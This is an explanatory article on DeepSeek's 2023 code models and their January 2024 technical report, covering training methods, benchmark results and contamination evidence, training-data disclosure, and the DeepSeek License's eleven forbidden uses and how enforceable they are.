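# DeepSeek-Coder: The November 2023 Code Models and the January 2024 Technical Report

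## The models, their documents and how they were trained

DeepSeek-Coder is a family of language models for programming that the Chinese company DeepSeek released around the start of November 2023. A language model predicts what comes next in a text. These models work mainly with source code, and can complete a half-written function, fill a gap in a file or write a sorting algorithm on request. They have between 1.3 billion and 33 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek published the models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. DeepSeek-Coder was the company's first release, more than a year before the R1 model made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

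### Who released what, and when

DeepSeek began as a hobby of the fund manager Liang Wenfeng, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025). Liang set it up as a separate firm in July 2023, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, owned and financed it.

The first models came out about three months later, over several days. DeepSeek's (2023) upload logs on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, start on 23 October 2023, when a staff member created the page for a model with 6.7 billion parameters ("6.7B"). DeepSeek uploaded that model on 28 October and a 5.7B model on 31 October. The page for the largest chat model, at 33B, dates from 1 November, and DeepSeek edited its description every day until 5 November. Epoch AI, a research group, lists 2 November as the release date in its model database entry *DeepSeek Coder 33B*.

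Most sizes come in two versions. The base model is pretrained on raw code and text; it continues whatever text it gets and does not follow instructions reliably. The instruct model is the base model trained further on instructions and answers, and is the version to use for chat.

On 25 January 2024 DeepSeek uploaded v1.5, a revised model with about 7B parameters. *DeepSeek-Coder*, the technical report by Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), appeared the same day and was revised a day later. Liang is the last of its 13 authors.

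DeepSeek lists four model sizes on its project site (1.3B, 5.7B, 6.7B and 33B). Guo and colleagues describe only three, leaving out the 5.7B model. DeepSeek also omits it from its Hugging Face collection of the series, which holds eight models (base and instruct versions of 1.3B, 6.7B, 7B v1.5 and 33B). The 5.7B model does have its own page, where DeepSeek says it was trained on 2 trillion tokens and uses multi-query attention, a memory-saving design in which the parallel "heads" that relate tokens to each other share one set of stored values.

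### The documents

A reader who wants to check a claim about the release has five kinds of document to consult:

- The project site is the advertisement, with the sizes, the headline claims and charts of scores.
- The README on GitHub, a site for sharing code, is the manual. In it DeepSeek explains how to run the models and train them further, and outlines the original training in three steps.
- Each model has a model card, the page that accompanies it on Hugging Face. The card that DeepSeek wrote for the 33B instruct model contains a short description, sample code and a note on the license, and little else.
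- The DeepSeek License governs the weights, while the code on GitHub has the separate and permissive MIT license. The copy in Ollama's *deepseek-coder*, a listing from a maker of software for running models at home, has the heading "Version 1.0, 23 October 2023".
- The technical report is the place for methods and test results.

DeepSeek provides the weights of the 33B instruct model in two file formats, each split into seven files that total about 67 gigabytes. Ollama offers a 4.7-gigabyte compressed version of the 6.7B base model, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop.

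### Pretraining and the missing middle

Software first splits text into tokens, which are often a few characters of code. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable at each position in existing text, by minimizing the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. DeepSeek pretrained its models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code by its own account, using clusters of Nvidia A100 and H800 chips.

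Next-token prediction suits writing code at the end of a file, but much programming happens in the middle, where the code below the cursor matters as much as the code above. DeepSeek therefore added a second training task, fill-in-the-middle. The training program cuts a file into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, then reorders them as prefix, suffix, middle, with special markers at the boundaries. The model still predicts one token at a time from left to right, but when it reaches the middle, it has already processed the code on both sides. In an example from DeepSeek's README, the 6.7B base model receives a sorting function without the line that opens its loop and supplies the right line.

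Guo and colleagues tested how often training should rearrange files in this way, using the 1.3B model and only the Python part of their data. They compared four settings: no rearranged files, 50%, 100%, and a variant at 50% called masked span prediction, which hides several stretches of a text and trains the model to restore them all. To measure infilling, they removed single lines from solutions to Python problems and had the model restore them. The model trained at 100% did best at this and worst at ordinary completion, so there is a trade-off between the two skills. At 50%, the prefix-suffix-middle format beat masked span prediction. They chose 50% as a compromise and used it for the whole family. They based this choice on one small model and one language, and did not report repeating the comparison at 33B, where the balance might differ.

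The finished models did well at infilling, though less uniformly than the technical report suggests. On a benchmark of single missing lines in Python, Java and JavaScript, the 33B base model restored 81.2% of the lines exactly, and the 6.7B model, with about a fifth of the parameters, restored 80.7%. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend the 6.7B model for code completion tools. They also write that even the 1.3B model outperformed StarCoder and CodeLlama, the leading open code models of 2023. Its average of 70.4% was just above the 69.7% of StarCoder and of the 7B CodeLlama, but the 13B CodeLlama reached 75.5%, and on Python alone the 1.3B model was behind all three.

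### A longer window, and a first disagreement

The context window is the longest stretch of tokens that a model can process at once. DeepSeek began with a window of 4K (about four thousand tokens), which is too short for a project of several files, and then extended it to 16K.

DeepSeek-Coder uses rotary position embedding, which turns each token's position into a set of rotation angles. A model trained only on 4K windows has had no training on the angles for position 10,000. To extend the context window, Guo and colleagues divided all positions by four, which fits a 16K sequence into the original 4K range, and raised the base frequency, a constant that controls how fast the angles change, from 10,000 to 100,000. They then trained the model further to adapt it to these changes. In theory the new encoding can handle 64K tokens, but they found the output most reliable within 16K.

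The documents differ on how much training the 16K stage took. In the README, DeepSeek gives 1.8 trillion tokens for the 4K stage and 200 billion for the 16K stage, which add up to the advertised 2 trillion. Guo and colleagues describe 1,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 16K tokens. That is about 8.4 billion tokens (1,000 × 512 × 16,384), roughly a twenty-fourth of the README's 200 billion.

The 1,000 steps may have been only the last part of a longer stage, or the recipe may have changed between November and January. DeepSeek does not reconcile the figures in either document. The gap is nearly a tenth of all pretraining, so it matters to anyone who wants to repeat the work or estimate its cost. It also affects how practical the method is, since extending the context takes little compute with 8 billion tokens but far more with 200 billion.

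### Instruction tuning and the scores of January 2024

In the last stage, DeepSeek turned base models into instruct models by training them on 2 billion tokens of instructions with answers, a thousandth of the pretraining total. It used a special token to mark the end of each turn in a conversation. Guo and colleagues report 4 million tokens per step, so the stage took about 500 steps.

Its effect on test scores was large. Guo and colleagues measured pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's first program passes all tests, on two standard benchmarks of the time. HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, which the models attempted without worked examples. MBPP has 500 simple Python problems, for which the models saw a few examples first. DeepSeek ran the competing models itself, with the same scripts.

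| Model | HumanEval (Python) | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 34B, base | 48.2% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, base | 34.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, base | 49.4% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, base | 56.1% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, instruct | 65.2% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, instruct | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, instruct | 79.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.2% | 70.8% |
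| GPT-4 | 84.1% | 80.0% |

These numbers are history, but they explain why the release drew attention. Among open models the lead was clear. The 33B base model beat CodeLlama 34B, Meta's model of about the same size, by 8 points on HumanEval and 11 on MBPP, and the 6.7B model edged past it with a fifth of the parameters. (On DS-1000, a benchmark of data science tasks, the 6.7B model stayed behind, at 30.5% to 34.3%.)

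DeepSeek-Coder's results are closer to those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo than Guo and colleagues imply in the technical report's summary, where they write that it "surpasses" GPT-3.5. The 33B instruct model solved 130 of 164 HumanEval problems to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 125, and 350 of 500 MBPP problems to its 354. That is roughly a tie, and DeepSeek calls the MBPP results "comparable" in the README. Versions of HumanEval in other programming languages support the claim better. Across eight languages, the 33B model averaged 69.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 64.9%, and DeepSeek's model was ahead in every language except TypeScript. GPT-4 averaged 76.5% and also kept a wide lead on newer contest problems from the site LeetCode.

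Instruction tuning helped far more on HumanEval than on MBPP. The 1.3B model, for example, gained 30 points on HumanEval and 3 on MBPP. This may be partly because the examples in MBPP already show a base model what kind of answer to produce. The instruction data may also have resembled HumanEval's problems, and Guo and colleagues say too little about that data to rule this out.

### Version 1.5, and a second disagreement

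DeepSeek started v1.5 from the 7B base model of DeepSeek-LLM, its general-purpose family from late November 2023, rather than from random parameters as before. It continued pretraining that model on a mixture that was 70% code. Guo and colleagues then ran the same tests on the old 6.7B models and the new ones.

The new base model did slightly worse in programming, falling from 44.7% to 43.2% on the multilingual HumanEval and from 60.6% to 60.4% on MBPP. It improved substantially on other tests, rising from 43.2% to 62.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solved by writing programs, and from 36.6% to 49.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The new instruct model likewise lost 2 points on HumanEval and gained about 10 on GSM8K.

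Guo and colleagues conclude that the best code models are those built on strong general models, because programming an answer requires first understanding the request. The experiment is consistent with that view but can't establish it. The v1.5 model started from the already trained DeepSeek-LLM, so it had been trained on more text than the 6.7B model, and on a different mixture. It also involved trade-offs that the benchmark table doesn't show. DeepSeek trained v1.5 with only next-token prediction and a 4K window, giving up the fill-in-the-middle task and the long context it had promoted in November.

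The documents also conflict on the amount of extra training. In the technical report, Guo and colleagues put it at 2 trillion tokens in the section on v1.5 but at 2 billion in the conclusion. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because DeepSeek also gives 2 trillion on the model card, and 2 billion would be very little for gains of this size. The model card lists a later stage of training on 2 billion tokens of instruction data, which is probably where the wrong number came from. The technical report has other slips of this kind, such as calling the 33B instruct model "34B" at one point.

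### Where the 33B model stands now

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from 41 benchmarks to put models from different years on one scale, giving more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and a version of GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In early December 2026, DeepSeek-Coder 33B had a score of 77 and ranked 238th of 248 models, while the best model had 173. The smaller 6.7B model has a score of 69, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek Coder 6.7B*.

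The 33B model ranked low from the start. At its release it was 23rd of the 30 models that Epoch AI tracked, midway through what Epoch AI describes as GPT-4's roughly one year at the top. It could rank this low while leading the open code models because none of the four results in Epoch AI's entry for it comes from a programming test. They cover language understanding, school mathematics, science questions and general knowledge. The entry gives a score of 35% on GSM8K. Guo and colleagues got 60.7% from the 33B base model on the same benchmark by letting it write code to work out the answers.

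## The training data: what was disclosed and what tests found

Source code made up 87% of DeepSeek-Coder's pretraining data. Another 10% was English text about programming, from Markdown documentation files on GitHub and from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Guo and colleagues included it to help the models with tasks such as using software libraries and fixing bugs. The remaining 3% was Chinese articles unrelated to code, included to improve the models' Chinese.

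The code takes up 798 gigabytes (GB), in 603 million files and 87 languages. Java has the largest share at 19%, followed by Python at 15% and C++ at 11%. More than twenty smaller languages, including R, Julia and PowerShell, have almost the same amount, between 0.89 and 0.92 GB each, so DeepSeek probably capped them, though Guo and colleagues do not mention a cap. Rust, a popular language, has only 0.6 GB.

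### How DeepSeek built the code dataset

DeepSeek started with public GitHub repositories (collections of project files) created before February 2023. It applied rules similar to StarCoder's to discard files that were unlikely to be useful code. The rules removed files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters or that had any line over 1,000, files in which less than a quarter of the characters were letters, and web pages with little visible text. JSON and YAML files, which often hold data, were kept only if they had between 50 and 5,000 characters. This filtering cut the data to 32.8% of its original size.

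DeepSeek then sorted the files in each repository so that each one came after the files it depends on, and joined them into one long training example. It found the dependencies by searching for the commands that load other files, such as "import" in Python and "include" in C. Earlier code models mostly trained on separate files, even though a file in a project often depends on others.

In a project with three files, for example, "utils" holds helper functions and depends on nothing, "model" imports "utils", and "train" imports both. The sorting program counts each file's dependencies (its in-degree), which gives 0 for "utils", 1 for "model" and 2 for "train". It places the file with the lowest count, "utils", and subtracts one from the count of every file that depends on it. Now "model" has 0 and "train" has 1, so "model" comes next and "train" goes last. In training, the helper functions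 therefore come before the code that uses them. DeepSeek also put a comment with the file's path at the top of each file.

The textbook version of this algorithm, a topological sort, places only files with a count of 0, so it gets stuck on cycles. If "utils" also imported "model", the counts would be 1, 1 and 2, and no file could go first. DeepSeek's version places the file with the lowest count, even if that count isn't 0. It would place "utils" or "model", lowering the other's count to 0, and then continue as before. The program always finishes, though one file in the cycle still comes before a file it imports.

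With larger sets of circular imports, the rule can place a file before one it depends on. If three files all import each other, each has a count of 2. A fourth file that imports just one of them has a count of 1, so it goes first.

DeepSeek then removed near-duplicates, comparing whole repositories because removing single files would have left projects incomplete. This method can leave many copies of a file that appears in otherwise different projects. Next, DeepSeek used a compiler, a "quality model" and further rules to remove code with syntax errors, poor readability or low modularity. Guo and colleagues do not describe the quality model or say how much code it rejected.

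DeepSeek also tried to prevent contamination, which occurs when training data contains test problems or their solutions and inflates scores. It removed code that shared a 10-gram (a run of ten consecutive words or symbols) with any of four benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP, and the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH. For test strings of three to nine words or symbols, it looked for exact matches. Such filters catch verbatim copies, but Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiveCodeBench* that simple rephrasing can get past them. The four benchmarks also don't include problems from contest sites such as LeetCode.

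### Whether sorting the files helped

Repository-level training had a small effect in Guo and colleagues' experiment, although they list it among their main contributions and write that it can "significantly boost" code generation across files.

The technical report uses CrossCodeEval, a benchmark in which a model has to complete code that depends on another file in the same project. It compares the 6.7B base model with a version pretrained on separate files. A search program gave both versions up to 512 tokens of related code from the rest of the project. The scores below are the share of completions that match the original code exactly.

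| Language | Sorted repositories, no retrieval | Separate files, with retrieval | Sorted repositories, with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 9.53% | 16.02% | 16.14% |
| Java | 10.80% | 16.64% | 17.72% |
| TypeScript | 9.59% | 13.23% | 14.03% |
| C# | 5.26% | 14.48% | 16.23% |

Repository-level training added 1.75 points in C#, about 1 point in Java and TypeScript, and 0.12 points in Python, where a looser measure of similarity fell slightly. The word "significantly" overstates gains of this size, particularly without margins of error. Retrieval added far more, between 4 and 11 points.

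The experiment may also understate the benefit of sorting whole repositories, because Guo and colleagues limited the input to 2,048 tokens. Sorting should help most when a long stretch of the project fits into the window. They did not report a comparison at 16K tokens, or one without retrieval. The idea may well be good, but the technical report has limited evidence for it.

### What the technical report leaves out

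Guo and colleagues do not mention:

- any filter by source-code license
- a way for programmers to opt out
- the handling of personal data, such as names, email addresses and passwords in code
- the source of the instruction data, which they describe only as "helpful and impartial human instructions" in the format of Alpaca, an earlier model
- the number of passes that training made over the data.

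DeepSeek may have done some of this without writing about it, but a reader has no way to tell.

By a rough estimate, training went over the code about 8.5 times. Code was 87% of the 2 trillion training tokens, or about 1.74 trillion. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of StarCoder's data as 783 GB and about 200 billion tokens, or 3.9 bytes per token. At that rate, DeepSeek's 798 GB of code is about 204 billion tokens. DeepSeek's tokenizer is different, however, and at 3 bytes per token the estimate would be 6.5 passes. Both estimates assume that DeepSeek used all of the code equally often.

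The advertised 2 trillion tokens are therefore the total used in training, counting repeats, and the amount of distinct text was several times smaller. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorize passages and reproduce them. The missing license filter matters because reproduced code can carry license conditions. Permissive licenses allow almost any reuse but usually require credit, while copyleft licenses require that software built on the code carry compatible terms.

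BigCode, the research collaboration that developed StarCoder, was more open about this. It started with over 102 terabytes of code and kept 6.4 terabytes under permissive licenses, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). StarCoder's training data is a subset of that collection. BigCode also let programmers check whether the collection included their code and ask for its removal. Automated license detection can mistake restricted code for permissive code and vice versa, so the collection probably still included some restricted code. DeepSeek borrowed StarCoder's quality rules and ended up with a dataset of nearly the same size, but did not describe a similar license filter or opt-out.

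Xu and colleagues measured how often code models reproduce licensed code. They gave 14 popular models the openings of 4,187 widely reused Python functions and had the models write the rest. They counted an output as "strikingly similar" only if the original function was more than ten lines long and fairly complex, the output closely matched it, and at least one comment was identical. Even top-performing models produced such copies for 0.88% to 2.01% of the functions, and most models failed to give accurate license information for the copied code.

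Those rates give a rough idea of how often code models copy in general, but do not establish how often DeepSeek-Coder does. A license filter would not have solved the whole problem either. WizardCoder, which was built on StarCoder and its permissively licensed data, reproduced 24 of 10,000 functions from that data by the same standard, and many of them would still require attribution.

### Testing the cutoff date

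Guo and colleagues write in one place that the repositories in the training data date from before February 2023, and in another that the code itself does. The second claim is much stronger, because programmers keep adding files to old repositories.

Programming contest problems are useful for checking this because each has a publication date. If a model's score drops sharply on problems published after a certain month, the earlier ones were probably in its training data. Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench for this purpose, with 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, nearly all from the contest sites LeetCode and AtCoder. The 33B base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September. The 33B instruct model's score also dropped sharply on problems published after August.

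There are only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, so each monthly score is noisy, but a fall from 60% to nothing is hard to put down to chance. Harder problems are not a good explanation either, because GPT-4-Turbo and several other models showed no comparable drop. On AtCoder, DeepSeek's scores were fairly stable from month to month. Jain and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data likely included contest problems. (They date the release of DeepSeek's models to September 2023, about two months too early, but this does not affect the scores.)

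An earlier test, reported in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), gives a different date. It tried the 33B instruct model on easy problems from a third site, Codeforces. The model solved 32.74% of those from before March 2023 and 9.03% of later ones. This drop fits the stated cutoff, but CodeLlama's score also fell, from 10.30% to 4.52%, and DeepSeek-Coder's scores were already declining on problems from the years before the cutoff. Huang and colleagues only "speculate" that most of the later problems were new to the models. It is therefore hard to tell from these figures whether the drop reflects a cutoff or a gradual decline.

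The LeetCode results are harder to reconcile with the February 2023 cutoff. One possible explanation is that many programmers add their LeetCode solutions to the same repository for years. A repository created in 2021 would pass DeepSeek's filter, and if DeepSeek downloaded it in late summer 2023, it would contain that summer's problems. This is a guess, since Guo and colleagues do not give the download date. The StackExchange text and the Chinese articles have no stated cutoff, so they could also have contained those problems.

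Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in their own benchmark. They collected 180 problems from LeetCode contests held between July 2023 and January 2024, hoping these were too recent to appear in the training data, and prepared 100 test cases for each. The 33B instruct model solved 27.8%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 23.3% and GPT-4-Turbo 40.6%. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4-Turbo did better on the July and August contests, and that they cannot rule out contamination. DeepSeek-Coder's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo is eight problems (50 against 42), so two contaminated months could explain all of it. Guo and colleagues do not report scores without those months.

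To avoid contamination, Jain and colleagues compared models only on problems from September 2023 onward. The 33B instruct model solved 23.6% of these, and on the easy ones it was one of three open models that came close to or beat commercial models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. These results are more consistent with a rough tie with GPT-3.5-Turbo than with the technical report's claim that DeepSeek's models surpass it.

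The 33B instruct model was 4.3 points behind GPT-4-Turbo on a stricter version of HumanEval, but 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench, which has newer problems. The smallest instruct model had an even larger gap between the two benchmarks, scoring 59.8% on the stricter HumanEval and 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. The base models had no such gap. This strengthens the suspicion that DeepSeek's instruction data resembled HumanEval's problems, although it could also mean that the data was too narrow.

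Contamination may also affect other researchers' results. In *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models*, Majdoub and Ben Charrada (2024) had five open models repair 4,253 faulty programs. DeepSeek-Coder's 33B instruct model fixed the most, about two-thirds, compared with 59% for Llama 3 70B. But the programs came from LeetCode solutions with an average release date of April 2023, when DeepSeek may still have been collecting training data.

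### What DeepSeek disclosed about later models

DeepSeek has not become much more open about its data since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of transparency. The companies averaged 41 points, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. DeepSeek did not submit a report on its practices, so Wan and colleagues compiled one from public documents. They found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

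Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which covers the R1 model, gives DeepSeek credit for 5 of the 20 indicators on data: the size of the data, the sources and purpose of synthetic data, and the methods and purpose of data processing. DeepSeek got no credit for naming public datasets, identifying its web crawler and an opt-out, giving the mix of subject areas, or describing the data well enough for others to replicate it.

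DeepSeek now discloses less about its data mix than it did for DeepSeek-Coder, for which it published exact shares of code, English and Chinese, and a breakdown by programming language. It discloses somewhat more about personal data and copyright. It now says it screens its training data for personal information and potential infringement, though Stanford CRFM gave it no credit for explaining how.

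## The DeepSeek License and its forbidden uses

DeepSeek-Coder's code is under the MIT License, a short standard text that allows almost any use if the copyright notice stays in place. The weights are under the much longer DeepSeek License, which ends with a list of eleven forbidden uses (DeepSeek, 2023). Someone who sees only the MIT notice on GitHub could easily miss these restrictions.

### The main clauses

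Clause 2 grants everyone a free, worldwide, irrevocable copyright license to copy, change, publish and sublicense the models. Clause 3 gives similar rights to any DeepSeek patents that the models rely on, but a user who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent, loses those patent rights. The license sets no limit on a user's revenue or number of customers.

The conditions apply when someone passes the model on. Under clause 4a, they must put the use restrictions into their own agreement with the next user "as an enforceable provision" and tell that user about them. They must also hand over a copy of the license, mark the files they changed and keep the copyright notices. Beyond that, they can set their own terms. This resembles copyleft, except that only the restrictions carry over, and nobody has to publish their modified weights.

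Two definitions broaden this duty. "Distribution" includes hosting, so a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet must meet the same conditions as one that hands out copies. (The GNU GPL, the best-known copyleft license, has no such rule for hosting.) "Derivatives" include models trained on DeepSeek-Coder's output to make them perform similarly. If a developer has the 33B model solve 100,000 programming exercises and trains a small model to imitate the answers, the restrictions apply to the small model even though it contains none of DeepSeek's parameters.

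DeepSeek claims no rights in the model's output, and clause 6 makes the user accountable for it. The clause also forbids any use of the output that would breach the license. This matters for a code model because its output is software that may run for years. On a literal reading, a contractor who uses the model to write part of a missile guidance program breaks the ban on military use, even if no army runs the model.

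In clause 7, DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that violates the license. This has little practical effect on downloaded weights, because DeepSeek has no way to switch them off.

Clause 9 contains a rare statement about the training data: "This Model may contain personal information and works with IP rights." DeepSeek adds that the license gives users no lawful basis for processing such information or works, and that users alone bear the risk. The warning is realistic, since the technical report describes no filtering by source-code license. But the users who bear the risk can't check the training data, because DeepSeek never published it.

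The remaining clauses are mostly standard. DeepSeek offers no warranty and accepts almost no liability, and a company that offers its own customers a warranty has to cover any resulting claims against DeepSeek. Under clause 14, Chinese law governs the agreement, and only the courts where DeepSeek's Hangzhou company is domiciled can hear disputes.

### The eleven forbidden uses

DeepSeek took most of the license, often word for word, from Rombach, Esser and contributors' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the license of the image generator Stable Diffusion. "RAIL" stands for "responsible AI license", which lets people use a model freely except for certain purposes. BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM, had offered a RAIL for any AI model. BigCode then adapted it for StarCoder, in a version that OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* dates to 4 May 2023. DeepSeek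 could therefore have started from a license written for code models.

The table groups the eleven items of Attachment A and compares them with both earlier licenses.

| Group | Forbidden under the DeepSeek License | CreativeML Open RAIL-M | BigCode Open RAIL-M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | Breaking the law or infringing other people's lawful rights | Breaking the law only | Breaking the law only |
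| General | Military use "in any way" | Not included | Not included |
| Content | Verifiably false information meant to harm others | Same | Same |
| Content | "Inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements" | Not included | Not included |
| Content | Personal information, without authorization or for unreasonable use | Only if it can be used to harm someone | Only if meant to harm someone |
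| Content | Defamation, disparagement and harassment | Same | Only if intentional |
| Vulnerable people | Exploiting or harming minors | Same | Same |
| Vulnerable people | Exploiting a group's weaknesses to distort behavior in harmful ways | Same | Only if intentional |
| Decisions about people | Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations | Same | Similar, with an exception for disclosure |
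| Decisions about people | Discrimination or harm based on social behavior or personality | Same | Only if intended |
| Decisions about people | Discrimination based on legally protected characteristics | Same | Only if intended |

DeepSeek kept nine of the eleven forbidden uses in the Stable Diffusion license and reworded two of them. The more important change is to the restriction on personal information, which now depends on whether the use is authorized rather than whether it could cause harm. A user who has the model compile a harmless list of programmers' email addresses could breach DeepSeek's version but not the original.

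The ban on military use is new and has no exceptions or definitions. It clearly covers weapons software. It is unclear whether the ban also covers an army's payroll system or a defense company's website, though the phrase "in any way" suggests a broad reading.

The item on "inappropriate content" is the vaguest on the list. The license does not define "inappropriate" or specify whose regulations count. A user in France could argue that only French rules apply there, but a court in Hangzhou, applying Chinese law, might use Chinese content rules, which cover political speech that is legal in France. Users have fewer occasions to break this rule with a code model than with a chatbot.

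DeepSeek dropped two items. One prohibited giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. The other prohibited generating information, such as predictions that someone will commit a crime, for use in the justice system, law enforcement, immigration or asylum. A police force can therefore use DeepSeek-Coder if it follows the other restrictions, including the one on fully automated decisions.

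BigCode's list had fourteen items, including bans on malware, on impersonating people to deceive others, and on publishing machine-generated content without labeling it. DeepSeek's most surprising omission is a malware ban, since malware is the most obvious way to misuse a code model. Its general ban on illegal uses would cover most malware, but an explicit ban would be clearer.

### "Unrestricted commercial use"

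In the technical report's summary, Guo and colleagues write that the models have a "permissive license" that allows "unrestricted commercial use". Businesses can make money with the models without paying or getting approval, and they can keep their improved versions secret. But commercial use is not completely unrestricted, because the license forbids military use, even by paying customers.

DeepSeek's wording on the project site, "free for research and commercial use", is better, but DeepSeek also calls the models "open source" there. An open-source license, as usually defined, can't exclude fields of use. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licenses, classifies the license as "source-available" in its entry *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0*. The European Open Source AI Index notes in its entry on the later DeepSeek-Coder-V2 that the Open Source Initiative has not approved the license.

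### An example: selling a fine-tuned model

If a company fine-tunes the 6.7B instruct model on insurance software and sells access to it as a programming assistant, clause 4 applies in full. This is true even if the company never gives anyone the weights, because hosting counts as distribution under the license.

The company must include the use restrictions as binding terms in its terms of service, and the safest way is to copy in all eleven items. It must also tell customers that the restrictions apply to the model, give them a copy of the DeepSeek License, keep DeepSeek's notices and mark the files it modified. It can charge what it likes, but it can't suggest that DeepSeek endorses the product.

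The company then can't let customers use the assistant for some kinds of work, such as military software for a defense ministry. An insurer can use it to write a program that sorts claims for its staff. But if the program rejects claims with no human involved, the insurer may be breaking the rule on fully automated decisions, because clause 6 extends the restrictions to the output. If another customer trains a competing model to imitate the assistant, that model is also a derivative.

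The company must also "require" its users to comply. It is unclear whether a line in the terms of service is enough, or whether the company has to look for violations and act on them.

### Whether anyone can enforce the restrictions

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell raised this problem in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), nine months before DeepSeek adopted the wording. Mitchell examined the same two sentences in BigScience's license. The sentences require a developer to make the restrictions enforceable, but do not clearly require the developer to enforce them. Mitchell imagines that one company improves a released model and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone. Mitchell could not tell from the text whether the victim or the original developer could sue the stranger, or whether the original developer could force the company to sue.

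The DeepSeek License calls its copyright permission "irrevocable" and has no clause that ends it when a user breaks the rules. DeepSeek could argue that it granted the permission "subject to the terms" and that a forbidden use was never covered. A user could answer that an irrevocable permission can't be withdrawn. BigCode avoided much of this dispute by leaving the word out and making compliance an explicit condition of the grant.

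It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights, since they are numbers that a training program computed. If it does not, DeepSeek would have to rely on the license as a contract, which generally binds only those who agreed to it. DeepSeek's license is worded as an agreement but, unlike BigCode's, has no clause making it explicitly both a copyright license and a contract.

The best counterargument is that the license can deter misuse. Mitchell points out that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well without a lawsuit, at least against people who read the terms and have something to lose. A company with a legal department is likely to turn down a military contract rather than test the wording in court. Someone who runs the model privately to harass a neighbor has little reason to care about the terms, and DeepSeek would probably never find out.

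Mitchell cites no case in which a developer enforced such a list, and neither does *Open Source Licensing Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Application* (Teplitskiy, Howard and Kouadio, 2025), which discusses DeepSeek's restrictions from the point of view of companies that build on its models. The paper also makes the list sound stricter than it is by describing a ban on any use that would adversely affect a person's legal rights, when the item covers only fully automated decisions.

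### What happened to the restrictions in practice

The restrictions remained in some copies of the models but not in others. Two volunteers who published compressed versions of the 6.7B instruct model in November 2023 kept both the DeepSeek label and a license file (TheBloke, 2023, *deepseek-coder-6.7B-instruct-AWQ*; bartowski, 2023, *deepseek-coder-6.7b-instruct-exl2*). The chip maker NVIDIA hosts the same model under terms that link to DeepSeek's license (NVIDIA, *deepseek-coder-6.7b-instruct*).

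Two fine-tuned versions have the label "Apache 2.0", a permissive license with no list of forbidden uses. One is AIGym's *deepseek-coder-6.7b-chat*, from January 2024, and the other is from March 2026, according to Featherless' *leskode/deepseek-coder-6.7b-instruct* (2026). DeepSeek allows derivatives to have new license terms only if those terms include its restrictions, and the standard Apache text doesn't include them. The label alone doesn't prove a breach, because the developers could have added the restrictions elsewhere. Users who read only the label may think they can do what they like, but DeepSeek's conditions still apply to them because the developer of a fine-tune can't give away rights that DeepSeek withheld.

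These five examples are too few to estimate how often the restrictions get lost, but license conflicts in general are common. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the links between 12,180 software projects, 3,988 models and 708 datasets. It found at least one conflict in 52% of these supply chains, and 35.4% of all the items had no declared license. Many of the conflicts involved missing licenses or differences between permissive ones, so the 52% doesn't measure how often a list of forbidden uses was dropped. Developers confirmed 11 of the 60 conflicts reported to them and had fixed 8 by the time the paper was written.

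DeepSeek was also careless with its own license. The license file for the 6.7B instruct model is 13.8 kilobytes long, but a June 2024 copy of the v1.5 instruct model's page shows only an empty placeholder file. The file for the v1.5 base model was still empty in May 2025. Both v1.5 pages had the DeepSeek label, so the company probably meant the usual license to apply and forgot to upload the text. Still, a developer who downloaded v1.5 and wanted to pass on "a copy of this License" would have had to find one elsewhere.

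### The move to the MIT License

DeepSeek used the same license for its next models. It uploaded the license with a version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in September 2024 (DeepSeek, 2024) and included it in the first release of DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose model, that December.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1, including its weights, under the MIT License. In the press release, available in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, DeepSeek explained that it had based its own license on industry best practices, but that non-standard licenses could increase the "cognitive burden" on developers. It did not mention the forbidden uses or the restrictions on them.

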